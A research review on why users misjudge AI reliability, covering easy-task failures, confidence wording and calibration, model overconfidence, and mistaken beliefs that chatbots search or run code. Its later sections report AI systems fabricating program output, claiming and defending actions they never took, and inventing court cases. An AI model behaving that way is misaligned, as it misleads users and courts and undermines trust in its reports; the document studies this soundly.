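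The exam's error rates would also overstate how often models fail on easy questions in general, such as those in somebody's inbox, because the researchers deliberately looked for questions that a model had gotten wrong. The exam is still strong evidence against the belief that easy tasks need no checking, particularly when many of them depend on each other. If an AI agent gets each step of a job right 97% of the time, and its errors are independent, it has less than an even chance of finishing 23 steps without a mistake.

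Text-only questions that people find easy and models find hard seem to be getting rarer. The SimpleBench Team wrote more than 200 multiple-choice questions that rely on everyday reasoning and often contain a trick. Nine people averaged 83.7%, and Claude Fable scored 81.9%. The team has since crossed out its statement that people outperform every model it has tested.

### Pictures that people find easy

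Tests with images give a much more mixed result. Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *An Exam for Active Observers*, built ActiveVision, a test made up of tasks that require a person to keep looking back at a picture. In one, the viewer follows a tangled rope from end to end and lists the labels along it. In another, the viewer counts the separate patches of grassland in an aerial photograph. A program generated each layout, so the researchers knew the right answer, and an image model then made the layout look like a photograph.

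Three people averaged 96.1% on the 85 questions. GPT-5.5, the best of six leading models, got nine right, or 10.6%, and Claude Fable 5 got three. GPT-5.5 scored zero on 11 of the 17 kinds of task. Coding agents that could write their own image-analysis programs did better, at 24.7% to 50.6%, but they often failed to detect when a program had analyzed the image incorrectly. The tasks take people several seconds of careful looking, so "easy" here means that people get them right, though they might not call them trivial.

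Su, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *HumanSightBench*, collected 2,876 questions about pictures, such as how many eggs three trays can hold. They kept a question only if three people independently got it right, then removed those that current models had already mastered. GPT-6 Astra, the best of eight models, answered 65.6% of the questions correctly under generous marking that required only one right answer in three tries. No model scored above 27.5% on counting. Removing the mastered questions lowers these scores, so ActiveVision, although much smaller, is the fairer evidence of a gap between people and models.

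*FlowBench* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found models that beat people on a task that requires both sight and imagination. This counts against the conclusion a user might draw from the previous two results, that AI can't see. The model looks at a picture, reads about a hypothetical move of an object by a certain distance, and answers a multiple-choice question about the scene after the move, such as whether the object would be closer to the camera than its neighbour. Some pictures show real tabletops from videos of robots, and others show simulated rooms.

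| Test | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| ActiveVision | 96.1% | GPT-5.5: 10.6%; Claude Fable 5: 3.5% |
| HumanSightBench | All three checkers right on every question | GPT-6 Astra: 65.6% |
| FlowBench, real tabletops | 77.2% | GPT-6 Astra: 89.9%; Claude Fable 5.1: 88.9% |
| FlowBench, simulated rooms | 64.2% | GPT-6 Astra: 60.2%; Claude Fable 5.1: 56.6% |

Astra's lead over people on real tabletops, based on 403 human answers, is too large to be luck. Its four-point deficit in the simulated rooms could easily be chance, because that comparison had only 120 human answers. Both people and the models found the simulated rooms harder than the real tabletops, which is a rough form of difficulty concordance. But scores dropped 13 points for people and about 30 for Astra. A user who relied on their own sense of difficulty would have predicted Astra's drop but badly underestimated its size.

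The belief that "AI can't count" is evidently too coarse to help users decide what to check. GPT-6 Astra got 27.5% of HumanSightBench's counting questions right, even with three tries at each. On FlowBench's real tabletops, it got 82.3% of the questions about how many objects would be near the moved one, compared with 63.5% for people. Part of the difference comes from the tests, because FlowBench is multiple-choice and HumanSightBench excludes questions that models find easy.

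Greater skill does not seem to make a model's answers less like people's, at least for Gemini 3.1 Pro. *CogGym* (2026) compared the model's answers with those of human participants in experiments from 100 published papers. In a subset of experiments where the researchers also compared accuracy, Gemini's answers were more like people's where it was more accurate relative to them (a correlation of 0.72, though with a wide margin of error). It matched people least well on physical reasoning, where the average R² was 0.33 for experiments with images and 0.24 for those with video. R² measures how closely its answers followed people's from question to question, and a perfect match would be 1. Within some topics, Gemini matched people almost perfectly in one experiment and hardly at all in another.

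Zhou and colleagues followed a model's errors across the whole range of human difficulty on several tasks, and none of these tests repeats that. Their finding that errors rise with difficulty may still hold for ordinary text questions. But the 2026 results show that models still often fail some questions that people find easy, and that many of these questions involve pictures. Difficulty for people also differs from difficulty for the model, which researchers can try to estimate from the model's internal activity using small programs called probes.

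### How people react to easy mistakes

A user who holds this folk theory should be especially alarmed when an AI fails an easy task. If a chatbot can't add two receipts, for example, the user may also doubt its work on a tax return. Dreyfuss and Raux's lab experiments found that people treated such failures as strong evidence about an AI's overall performance, and also treated success on a task that humans find hard as strong evidence of general ability. They assumed that tasks hard for humans were also hard for the AI, which distorted their beliefs enough to cause bad decisions about when to use it.

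Dreyfuss and Raux also ran a field experiment with an AI that gives parenting advice. Some of its unhelpful answers resembled what a person might have said and others did not, but both kinds were equally uninformative about how good the AI was. Potential users trusted the AI less, and engaged with it less afterwards, when its answer was less like what they expected from a human. This makes it less likely that the lab result came only from the artificial setting. They concluded that making an AI seem more human can backfire, because it encourages people to judge it by human standards.

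Research on older automation has similar findings. Müller (2025), in *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation*, cites a 2006 study in which people distrusted a detection system and underestimated its reliability after it missed things that seemed easy to see. Müller's own study examined how people judge individual mistakes, using pictures of people near railway tracks. Müller highlighted some of the people in red by hand and presented the highlights as an AI's detections.

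In the first of three experiments, 33 participants watched 48 sequences of ten images and rated the AI's work from 0 to 100. In some sequences the AI found everyone. In others it missed someone who was hard to see, perhaps because they were small or partly hidden, or someone in plain view. Müller expected participants to rate the AI lower for missing a person in plain view. The plausibility of a miss and the number of images with a mistake did affect ratings, but some effects across the experiments were not as expected. The person's position relative to the tracks had the strongest influence.

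This is odd, because an instruction video had told participants that the AI could not assess danger and only had to detect people. They still marked it down for missing those at risk. This was reasonable in a sense, since missing a person on the tracks is far worse than missing one on the platform, but they were no longer rating how well the AI detected people. Something similar may happen with chatbots when a mistake on an easy task also has serious consequences, and the user attributes their harsh judgment to how easy the task was.

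*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) varied the number of AI errors separately from the difficulty of the tasks where they occurred. In the study, 577 US adults each watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams from written instructions and earned 10 cents for each correct prediction of whether it would succeed. The diagrams ranged from a line of three boxes to seven boxes with a fork. The tool failed on one, three or five of the ten, and the researchers decided at random whether the failures fell on the simplest diagrams or the most complex ones.

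Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, earning 50 cents whenever it succeeded. For each diagram, a computer drew a random price. Participants who bid at least that much paid the drawn price and used the tool, and those who bid less did neither. Under these rules, it makes sense to bid exactly what the chance is worth, which for someone who doesn't mind risk is 50 cents times the probability of success.

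| Errors seen in ten diagrams | Bid if the same success rate continued | Average bid |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 cents | 27 cents |
| 3 | 35 cents | 24 cents |
| 5 | 25 cents | 21 cents |

More errors led to lower bids, as the researchers had predicted. But the bids fell by only 6 cents between one error and five, although the change in the tool's record was worth 20 cents. This resembles the slow revision of beliefs that Biswas and colleagues found, but here participants had to write the instructions themselves, and those who bid low after a good record may have doubted their own ability to describe a diagram.

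The difficulty of the failed diagrams did not significantly affect bids. Participants who had seen failures on easy diagrams bid 23 cents on average, and those who had seen failures on hard ones bid 25 cents, a difference of about 1 cent before rounding. This surprised the researchers, who had expected failures on easy diagrams to make the tool seem unpredictable and so less attractive to cautious bidders.

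### Why the results may differ

The experiment could have missed a modest effect. Anthis and colleagues chose a sample size that would probably detect a difference of about 5 cents, but going from one error to five moved bids by only 6 cents. Making an error easy could therefore have as much effect as adding an error or two without being reliably detected. In one comparison, participants who had seen three easy failures bid about 2 cents less than those who had seen five hard ones. The result is good evidence against a large aversion to easy errors in this setting, but weak evidence against a small one.

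The choice of measure also matters. Dreyfuss and Raux examined both beliefs and choices, and Müller asked for ratings. Anthis and colleagues also found a significant difference when they used a questionnaire about how useful participants expected AI to be, with failures on easy tasks lowering expectations more than failures on hard ones. People may think less of a tool that fails on a simple diagram but still pay about the same to use it. An average bid could also hide a sensible adjustment if people who have seen failures on easy tasks bid less on simple diagrams and more on complex ones.

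The participants also had an unusually clear view of the tool's record. They saw all ten attempts, ordered roughly from easiest to hardest or the reverse, and then a summary with the error rate, so they had less need to guess the tool's general quality from a single embarrassing mistake. Chatbot users rarely get such a summary and may have to judge mostly from one bad answer.

Familiarity with AI may also matter. Among participants who rarely or never read or watched anything about AI, those who had seen five easy failures bid less than those who had seen five hard ones. Participants who followed the subject more closely showed no such difference. This analysis was exploratory, so the result needs to be replicated. A plausible explanation is that people who read about AI had already heard that it makes silly mistakes. If so, the folk theory might be weaker now than when Dreyfuss and Raux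 began their work.

Anthis and colleagues explain their result by separating two properties of the jagged frontier. "Alignment" is how well the frontier matches what the user already expects, which is narrower than the term's usual meaning in AI research, whether a system does what people want. "Clarity" is how certain the user is about where the frontier lies. Alignment makes clarity easier, because a user whose expectations are right needs only a few examples to confirm them. But users can also become certain about a frontier that doesn't match their expectations, through long experience or because the pattern is easy to notice.

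A pocket calculator is their example of a tool that is nothing like a person but causes no confusion, because everyone knows it can multiply eight-digit numbers instantly and can't understand a sentence. In the diagram experiment, failures on simple diagrams went against expectations but were about as easy to spot as failures on complex ones. If people care mainly about how clear the failures are, we would expect similar bids in both cases.

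The distinction also helps interpret the test results. The models Zhou and colleagues tested were fairly well aligned with expectations, since they failed more on harder questions, but they also made scattered errors on easy ones, so there was no clear level of difficulty below which a user could stop checking. A model that failed on every tangled rope and nothing else would be badly aligned with expectations, but its failure pattern would be perfectly clear, and most people would learn to trace the ropes themselves. Current models seem to be somewhere in between. They have recognizable trouble with images, but the same model can fail at counting in one set of pictures and beat people in another, so checking every answer that involves a picture would waste a lot of effort.

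Anthis and colleagues have not yet tested whether clarity is what matters. They propose an experiment in which the tool's errors either depend on something hard to notice, such as an unusual character in a label, or are random. They expect these errors to put people off more than easy failures did. They also suggest telling some participants the error pattern, which would show whether people can accept a strange pattern once they know it.

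## Taking a confident answer for a correct one

When users can't tell from a task whether an AI will fail at it, they may look for clues in the answer. A common folk theory is that a confident, detailed answer is more likely to be right than a brief or hesitant one. This is a reasonable way to judge a mechanic, who will probably hesitate when unsure what is wrong with the car. But a chatbot can write three fluent paragraphs defending a wrong answer, so its tone may reveal very little about whether it is right.

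A language model may still contain useful information about its own reliability. It writes by calculating a probability for each possible next piece of text, and right answers tend to get higher probabilities than wrong ones, but users normally see only the text. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how much of this information reaches users. They tested GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 each on 350 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, and GPT-4o-mini on 336 short-answer trivia questions.

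For the multiple-choice questions, the researchers took the model's probabilities for the letters A, B, C and D and scaled them to add up to 1. If the letters had probabilities of 0.45, 0.18, 0.18 and 0.09, for example, the total would be 0.90, and the model's confidence in A would be 0.45/0.90, or 50%. For the trivia, the model first gave an answer. The researchers then showed it the question and its answer, asked whether the answer was true or false, and used the probability of "true" as its confidence.

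In the first experiment, 122 people each saw 40 questions with one model's answers and explanations, and estimated the chance that each answer was right. They did not see the model's probabilities.

### Two gaps, worked through on ten answers

The calibration gap is how much less closely people's confidence in a model's answers matches the model's accuracy than the model's own confidence does. The discrimination gap is how much worse people are than the model at telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

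To measure calibration, Steyvers and colleagues sorted the answers into groups by confidence and calculated the expected calibration error (ECE):

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) · |c_b − a_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in group b, N is the total number of answers, c_b is the group's average confidence, and a_b is the share of its answers that are right. The best possible score is zero.

For discrimination, they used the measure that compares confidence in randomly drawn right and wrong answers, which is called the area under the curve (AUC):

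AUC = (1 / (R · W)) · Σ Σ I(c_i > c_j)

The sums run over every pair of a right answer i and a wrong answer j, and R and W are the numbers of right and wrong answers. I is 1 if the right answer received more confidence and 0 if it received less, and a tie usually counts as a half. The curve in the name plots the share of right answers against the share of wrong answers that someone would accept at each confidence threshold.

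Suppose a model gives ten answers, six of them right:

| Answer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result | right | right | right | right | right | right | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| Model's confidence | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 40% | 40% | 90% | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| User's confidence | 90% | 90% | 90% | 60% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 60% |

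Of ten answers, the model is 90% confident in five, four of which are right, and 40% confident in the other five, two of which are right. The user is 90% confident in eight, five of which are right, and 60% confident in the other two, one of which is right.

Model's ECE = 0.5 × |0.9 − 0.8| + 0.5 × |0.4 − 0.4| = 0.05

User's ECE = 0.8 × |0.9 − 0.625| + 0.2 × |0.6 − 0.5| = 0.24

The calibration gap is therefore 0.19. Six right answers and four wrong ones make 24 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The model's confidence is higher for the right answer in 12 pairs and tied in 10. Counting each tie as half, its AUC is (12 + 5)/24, or 0.71. The user's confidence is higher for the right answer in 5 pairs and tied in 16, so the user's AUC is (5 + 8)/24, or 0.54. The discrimination gap is 0.17.

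A user who gave 60% to all ten answers would have an ECE of zero but an AUC of only 0.50.

The real results were similar to the invented ones:

| Model | ECE, model | ECE, users | AUC, model | AUC, users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.104 | 0.264 | 0.751 | 0.589 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.154 | 0.291 | 0.746 | 0.602 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.141 | 0.165 | 0.781 | 0.593 |

People did a little better than guessing, so the explanations and their own knowledge helped them somewhat. On the trivia questions, they were almost as well calibrated as the model but still poor at telling which answers were wrong.

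The calibration results depend partly on how the researchers chose the questions. They wanted a roughly even spread of model confidence, so they included far more low-confidence answers than a random sample would. GPT-4o-mini got 85% of a larger set of 5,000 trivia questions right, but only 63% of the ones participants saw. Someone whose expectations came from ordinary use would look overconfident on such a selection. But the selection doesn't explain why people were so bad at telling right answers from wrong ones.

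Steyvers and colleagues suggest two reasons why the explanations sound more confident than the model's probabilities justify. Developers train models on people's preferences between answers, and people tend to prefer long, detailed ones. A model that has already produced an answer may also continue with whatever text best supports it. The experiment probably encouraged this, because the researchers gave the model its chosen answer and asked it to explain the choice. A model that reasons before answering might write a less one-sided explanation.

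### Length and wording

In a second experiment, with 179 people, Steyvers and colleagues had the models write explanations worded as sure, somewhat sure or not sure. Each came in a long version, a short version, and one with only the answer and the statement of confidence. For GPT-3.5, typical lengths were 115, 34 and 9 words.

People had more confidence in the longer versions, although the length came from an instruction and was unrelated to whether the answer was right. The extra detail did not help them find the errors. Their average AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with only a statement of confidence. This is fairly direct evidence against the "detailed" half of the folk theory.

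The statements of confidence also had a strong effect. If "I am not sure" makes people doubt an answer, a model could say so when its internal confidence is low. The researchers simulated this by keeping only the ratings where the wording happened to match the model's confidence. For GPT-3.5, they matched "not sure" to confidence of 65% or less, "somewhat sure" to 65–75%, and "sure" to anything higher.

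With matched wording, users' calibration error fell to 0.150 for GPT-3.5, 0.225 for PaLM 2 and 0.111 for GPT-4o-mini. Their AUC rose to 0.694, 0.652 and 0.689, which closed between a third and two thirds of the discrimination gap. These figures are somewhat optimistic, because the researchers chose the cut-offs that worked best on the same data. But when they averaged over all the cut-offs they tried for GPT-3.5, calibration error was 0.203 and AUC was 0.649, both still better than with the usual explanations. Nobody in the experiment used a system whose wording was consistently matched, so we don't know whether people would learn to trust its hedges or start ignoring them.

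Knowing which answers to doubt did not help participants choose better ones on the multiple-choice questions, because most of them didn't know the subjects. Across these experiments, participants were right 33% of the time when they overruled the model, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. A hedge from the model is more useful to someone who can look up the answer.

How much people rely on an answer also depends on the phrase that introduces it. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports that people relied on an answer 4% of the time when it began with "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% with "I'm pretty sure it's", 84% with "I'm pretty confident it's" and 96% with "I am certain it's". These percentages are all multiples of four, so each phrase was probably judged only about 25 times, and the 32-point difference between "pretty sure" and "pretty confident" may be partly due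 to chance. Still, it seems unwise for developers to treat these phrases as interchangeable.

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, tested hedges on people who were free to check the answers. They asked 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions. One group had no AI, and the others saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, half of which were wrong. Two of the AI groups saw hedges on a random half of the answers, with first-person hedges such as "I'm not sure, but" in one group and general ones such as "It's not clear, but" in the other.

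First-person hedges lowered participants' agreement with the AI from 81% to 75% and raised their accuracy from 64% to 73%. General hedges had smaller effects, which could have been due to chance. People without the AI were right 74% of the time, ten percentage points more than those who saw unhedged AI answers. They were also more likely to do their own internet search (93% compared with 19%). The researchers had fixed the AI's accuracy at 50%, so these results don't show that AI search is useless.

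An exploratory analysis separates the questions by whether the AI was right:

| What participants saw | Their accuracy when the AI was wrong | Their accuracy when the AI was right |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 64.7% | 77.9% |
| AI that never hedged | 33.0% | 88.5% |
| AI with first-person hedges: unhedged answers | 43.6% | 92.2% |
| AI with first-person hedges: hedged answers | 52.0% | 89.2% |
| AI with general hedges: unhedged answers | 32.8% | 94.8% |
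| AI with general hedges: hedged answers | 48.0% | 83.1% |

People who saw first-person hedges caught more errors even in the answers that had no hedge. Reading "I'm not sure" on some questions may have made them warier of the AI in general, and they were less keen to use it again. General hedges seem to have made people doubt only the answers that carried them, and lowered accuracy by about 12 percentage points when those answers were right. Each group had only 92 to 114 people, so these differences are suggestive at best. The hedges were placed at random, so they gave no information about which answers were wrong. A model that hedged mostly on its wrong answers should produce better results.

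### Explanations and sources

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, some of the same researchers then studied the explanations and sources that accompany an answer. Each of 308 people answered eight difficult factual questions with help from a fictional AI called Theta, which was wrong half the time. Its answers came with an explanation, three clickable sources, both, or neither. The table shows how often participants gave the same answer as Theta. The last column uses the measure of discrimination from the invented table of 100 answers, which is the share of wrong answers people rejected minus the share of right answers they rejected.

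| What came with the answer | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 points |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 points |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | +5.2 points |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | +3.0 points |

The choice of questions helps explain the negative scores. The researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong, so Theta's wrong answers often sounded more plausible than its right ones. Explanations made people agree more with both right and wrong answers, while sources alone increased agreement with right answers and reduced it with wrong ones. People given only sources still accepted about two thirds of the wrong answers.

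One reason is that 189 of the 308 participants never opened a source. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source gave the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had sources but didn't open any, though this may be partly because more careful people are more likely to click. Yet sources raised people's average confidence in their final answers whether Theta was right or wrong. All the sources in the experiment were real and mostly accurate, so the results don't show what happens when a chatbot gives a real link that fails to support its answer.

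Contradictions in an explanation gave people a better reason for doubt. For example, Theta answered that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent, which puts the share at roughly half. Participants agreed with wrong answers 70% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83% when it was consistent. Only three of the twelve wrong explanations had contradictions, so the difference may be partly due to those particular questions. The 70% is still worrying, because anyone who read the explanation closely had grounds to reject the answer. Shallow reading may also be one reason users in chat logs often don't object to confident wrong answers.

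In the same paper's think-aloud interviews, many of the 16 participants took ChatGPT's explanations as a more or less faithful account of how it had reached the answer. Three participants who knew a lot about language models disagreed, and one said the system was trained to give answers that look like explanations. If a user believes the explanation is a record of the work, a long and orderly explanation will seem like evidence of careful work.

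### Whether the model's own confidence is worth passing on

Wording that matches a model's confidence can help users only if the model tends to be more confident when it is correct. Steyvers and colleagues used the model's internal probabilities, which chatbots don't usually display. A user can ask a chatbot how sure it is, but the percentage it gives is also generated text and may not match the internal probability.

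Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models from the GPT, Claude and Llama families to estimate their chance of success on 1,140 short programming tasks before trying them. Every model overestimated its success rate. Most did better than chance at predicting which tasks they would solve, but newer and more capable models were not generally better at this. The Claude models were an exception and seemed to be improving.

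The researchers then offered each model nine tasks in a row. The model gained $1 if it succeeded and lost $1 if it failed, and it could decline any task. The researchers chose tasks so that it would fail about half. At the end of the series, every model still overestimated its chances of success. Some, such as Claude Sonnet 3.5, made more money by declining more often, but they became hardly any better at choosing which tasks to decline. The models' decisions were roughly rational given their estimates, so the losses came mainly from errors in the estimates.

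In both of these experiments, Barkan and colleagues had to switch off the models' extended reasoning, because a model could otherwise solve the task before giving its estimate. A third experiment used 499 longer software repairs, and they left extended reasoning on for some models. Those models judged their chances no better than the rest. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked.

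Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, found something similar with 100 harder repairs. They had one copy of a model write each repair and another estimate the chance that it worked. For all three models they tested, the estimates separated successes from failures slightly better before the second copy saw the repair than after. The differences were too small to be sure of, but one case shows how this could happen. The first estimate was 45%, because the repair depended on a technical name that the model might get wrong. The model raised its estimate to 82% after seeing a plausible-looking repair, but the repair failed. Like the people who read Theta's explanations, the model seems to have become more confident because a wrong answer was coherent.

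Asking the reviewing copy to look for bugs reduced overconfidence, but for GPT-5.2-Codex it lowered estimates by about the same amount for good and bad repairs. Kaddour and colleagues got better calibration by converting the model's stated confidence into the success rate usually observed at that confidence level. This cut the calibration error from 0.42 to 0.01, but it couldn't help separate good repairs from bad ones, because it left them ranked in the same order.

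Results on newer models are more mixed. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, gave models a short quiz on chart images and asked for a confidence score with each answer. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI* (2026) compares models' stated confidence with their accuracy in naming the author of a text.

| Model | Task | Average stated confidence | Actual success |
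|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | Judging finished repairs | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Judging finished repairs | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Judging finished repairs | 61% | 27% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Reading charts | 98% | 97% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Reading charts | 98% | 84% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Reading charts | 89% | 97% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Naming an author | 14% | 11% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Naming an author | 18% | 27% |

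For the repairs, "actual success" means the share that worked. Overconfidence is not universal, since both Fable models were right more often than their stated confidence implied. Three other recent Claude models had calibration errors of only about 0.07 when labelling texts for social scientists, according to *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (2026). But in *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026), two GPT-6 models overestimated their accuracy by 16 and 18 percentage points when checking text for invented claims. In *Blind Spots* (2026), every model overestimated its success on command-line tasks, by 13 to 41 points.

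Users therefore can't discount every chatbot's stated confidence by the same amount. On the chart quiz, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the same average confidence, but Gemini made about five times as many mistakes. The right discount depends on the model and the task, and most users have no record to work it out from. Sometimes no discount would help, because the stated confidence doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones. In *Confidently Wrong, Silently So*, a 2026 audit of a model that runs on users' own devices, the model's stated confidence averaged 98.8% on factual questions, but its AUC was 0.47, no better than chance. Researchers are training models to estimate their confidence more accurately, as in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026).

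Even a badly inflated estimate can be useful for choosing between tasks. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list open conjectures in geometry that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling. They removed unsuitable ones, leaving 87. The model's average estimate was 62%, but it settled only nine (10%). The calibration error was 0.51, and by another standard measure, giving every conjecture a 50% chance would have been more accurate. Part of this may come from the selection, since a list chosen for high estimates will tend to include conjectures whose chances the model overestimated.

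The model's AUC was still 0.71, about the same as that of older models' internal probabilities on much easier questions. With only nine successes, though, this figure is quite uncertain. The model settled 4 of the 17 conjectures to which it had given at least 75%, and 5 of the other 70. A mathematician with limited time would do well to start with those 17, but should expect about one in four to succeed, rather than the three in four or more that the model's estimates implied.

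## Assuming the tool searches, runs code or remembers

Users also judge an answer by what they think the tool did to produce it. Someone who asks a chatbot for three court cases and believes it looked them up will assume the cases exist. If it instead put the list together from patterns in its training text, their existence is the first thing to check. Similarly, a program seems safer to use if the user thinks the chatbot has already run it, and a recipe seems safer if the user thinks the chatbot remembers an allergy they mentioned last month.

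To test a user's belief that a tool searches, runs code or remembers, researchers need a record of what the product could do at the time and, ideally, of what it did for the answer in question.

### What programmers asked of a chatbot

For *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025), O'Brien, Alves and colleagues first catalogued mistaken beliefs that programmers might hold. They started with stories of confused users that about 45 software-engineering researchers shared at a workshop in Copenhagen in November 2024, then added findings from published studies.

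Users may believe that a particular product searches the web, tests its code before showing it, or keeps working after they leave. In one anecdote, an assistant told a user that a task would take several weeks, and the user came back weeks later to ask how it was going. Other beliefs are about language models in general, such as that giving a model more information always improves the result. One researcher's colleague thought that uploading a data file would stop a chatbot from making things up about the data.

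To find out which beliefs appear in practice, the researchers read conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024 with a chatbot that ran on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The chatbot could not search the web, run code, open files, produce images or remember earlier conversations, so it could not properly fulfil any request that depended on one of these features.

Two of the researchers each read 250 randomly chosen conversations that contained Python code. They set aside 92 that turned out not to be in English or not to involve Python. In 50 of the remaining 408, at least two researchers agreed that the user might have a misconception. The counts below add up to more than 50 because some conversations fell into several categories.

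| What the request seemed to assume the chatbot could do | Conversations |
|---|---|
| Open a web page, or know what is on it | 20 |
| Find errors that appear only when a program runs | 14 |
| Work out the value of an expression | 7 |
| Run a program | 4 |
| Remember an earlier conversation | 4 |
| Produce an image or other non-text output | 3 |
| Use the user's own computer | 3 |
| Restrict itself to certain sources | 2 |
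| Use the latest information | 1 |
| Clear the chat on command | 1 |
| Take some other action, such as using a named program | 1 |

In one conversation, a user gave the chatbot a link to a set of images and asked for a program to detect fractures in them. The chatbot wrote one, although it had no way of knowing how the files were organised. In another conversation, the chatbot explained why a homework program wasn't running, and the user asked, "did you call the function to make it run?"

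A third user asked for the value of what seems to have been an exponential. The chatbot wrote Python to calculate it, then printed what looked like the program's output, 2.117, without having run anything. The number is correct for e^0.75, so the user could not have told from the answer or its format that the output was fabricated.

None of this proves that the users held the beliefs in the table. Someone might paste in a link to see what happens. "Remove all errors from this program" could come from a user who thinks the chatbot runs programs, or from one who has found that blunt instructions work well. Some requests were probably homework questions, so the wording wasn't the user's own.

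The researchers found many conversations hard to classify. When three more members of the team labelled 29 of them, their agreement with the original labels was only 0.43 to 0.50, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Researchers usually treat 0.8 as strong agreement. The team agreed most often about web access and had more trouble with requests to fix errors, so the table's figure for web access (20) is more reliable than its figure for fixing errors (14).

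The 50 conversations are about 12% of those the researchers classified, but this isn't an estimate of how many users were mistaken. It would be too high if some users were only testing the chatbot, and too low if others assumed, without saying so, that it had checked its answer in a database. Such unstated beliefs may be why the researchers found little sign of misconceptions about language models in general. Many users pasted in error messages from their own computers, which suggests that they rightly didn't expect the chatbot to run the program and find the errors itself.

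Interviews combined with logs provide stronger evidence. O'Brien and colleagues cite an earlier study in which programmers described ChatGPT as searching Google, although the logs showed that it had no access to web search. The programmers can't have been testing the chatbot, because they were explaining what they thought it had done. Asking the chatbot what it did is a poor substitute for checking a log. O'Brien and colleagues also cite a 2025 analysis, which found that a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 model often claimed to have taken actions it hadn't taken and defended those claims when users challenged them.

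### Invented cases in court

In *Mata v. Avianca*, the best-known AI mistake in law, a lawyer took ChatGPT for a search engine and filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. A search engine can return irrelevant cases but doesn't normally make them up, so the lawyer saw no need to check that they existed. In June 2023, Judge P. Kevin Castel sanctioned two lawyers, writing that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law,'" as Hicks (2026) recounts in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*. The $5,000 penalty was for more than misunderstanding ChatGPT, because the judge also found that the lawyers had consciously avoided the truth and misled the court.

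Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, collects such cases in a public database, *AI Hallucination Cases*. A hallucination is false or invented content in an AI's output. The database contained 2,334 cases on 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). The cases come from dozens of countries, but the database covers the United States best because court records there are easier to obtain.

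Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, published a more detailed breakdown from 12 October, when the total was 2,184:

| Group | Cases |
|---|---|
| United States | 1,492 |
| US cases involving people who represented themselves | 885 |
| US cases involving lawyers | 587 |
| US lawyer cases in 2023 | 4 |
| US lawyer cases in 2024 | 14 |
| US lawyer cases in 2025 | 207 |
| US lawyer cases in 2026, up to 12 October | 361 |

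As well as invented cases, the problem includes real authorities cited for points they don't support. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) reports that 933 of the 2,203 cases in the database a week later involved this error.

Vaquill found a named tool in only 117 of the 587 US lawyer cases. About 57 of these mentioned ChatGPT or a GPT model, and roughly 30 to 40 mentioned a product sold to lawyers. ChatGPT may come up more often because it is more widely used, so these figures can't be used to compare error rates.

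An error enters the database only if a judge, a clerk or an opponent notices it, the court discusses it in a decision, and Charlotin finds that decision. He usually doesn't include a case based on an accusation alone, although he makes some exceptions. Mistakes that a lawyer corrects before filing are never counted. Nobody knows how many filings involve AI, so the database can't be used to calculate an error rate.

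This makes trends hard to interpret. Suppose 1,000 filings contain invented cases one year and courts catch 10% of them. If 500 filings contain them the next year and courts catch 40%, the database grows by 100 cases in the first year and 200 in the second, even though the number of bad filings halved.

Recent figures seem to show a fall, from 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 in the fourth by 23 November. Charlotin mostly credits better models and tools, and told Robert that he doesn't think there are that many cases, all things considered. But delays in finding decisions may explain some of the fall. The database had about 712 decisions at the end of December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By October 2026, it had 939 from before 2026. More than 200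 older decisions were therefore added late, and the counts for the latest quarters will probably rise too.

Newer models also may not invent fewer citations. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) found that the number of filings with invented citations was growing year to year. Demir says they also compared eight generations of ChatGPT models and found no steady improvement. GPT-5.1 invented citations more often than the best version of GPT-4o from mid-2024.

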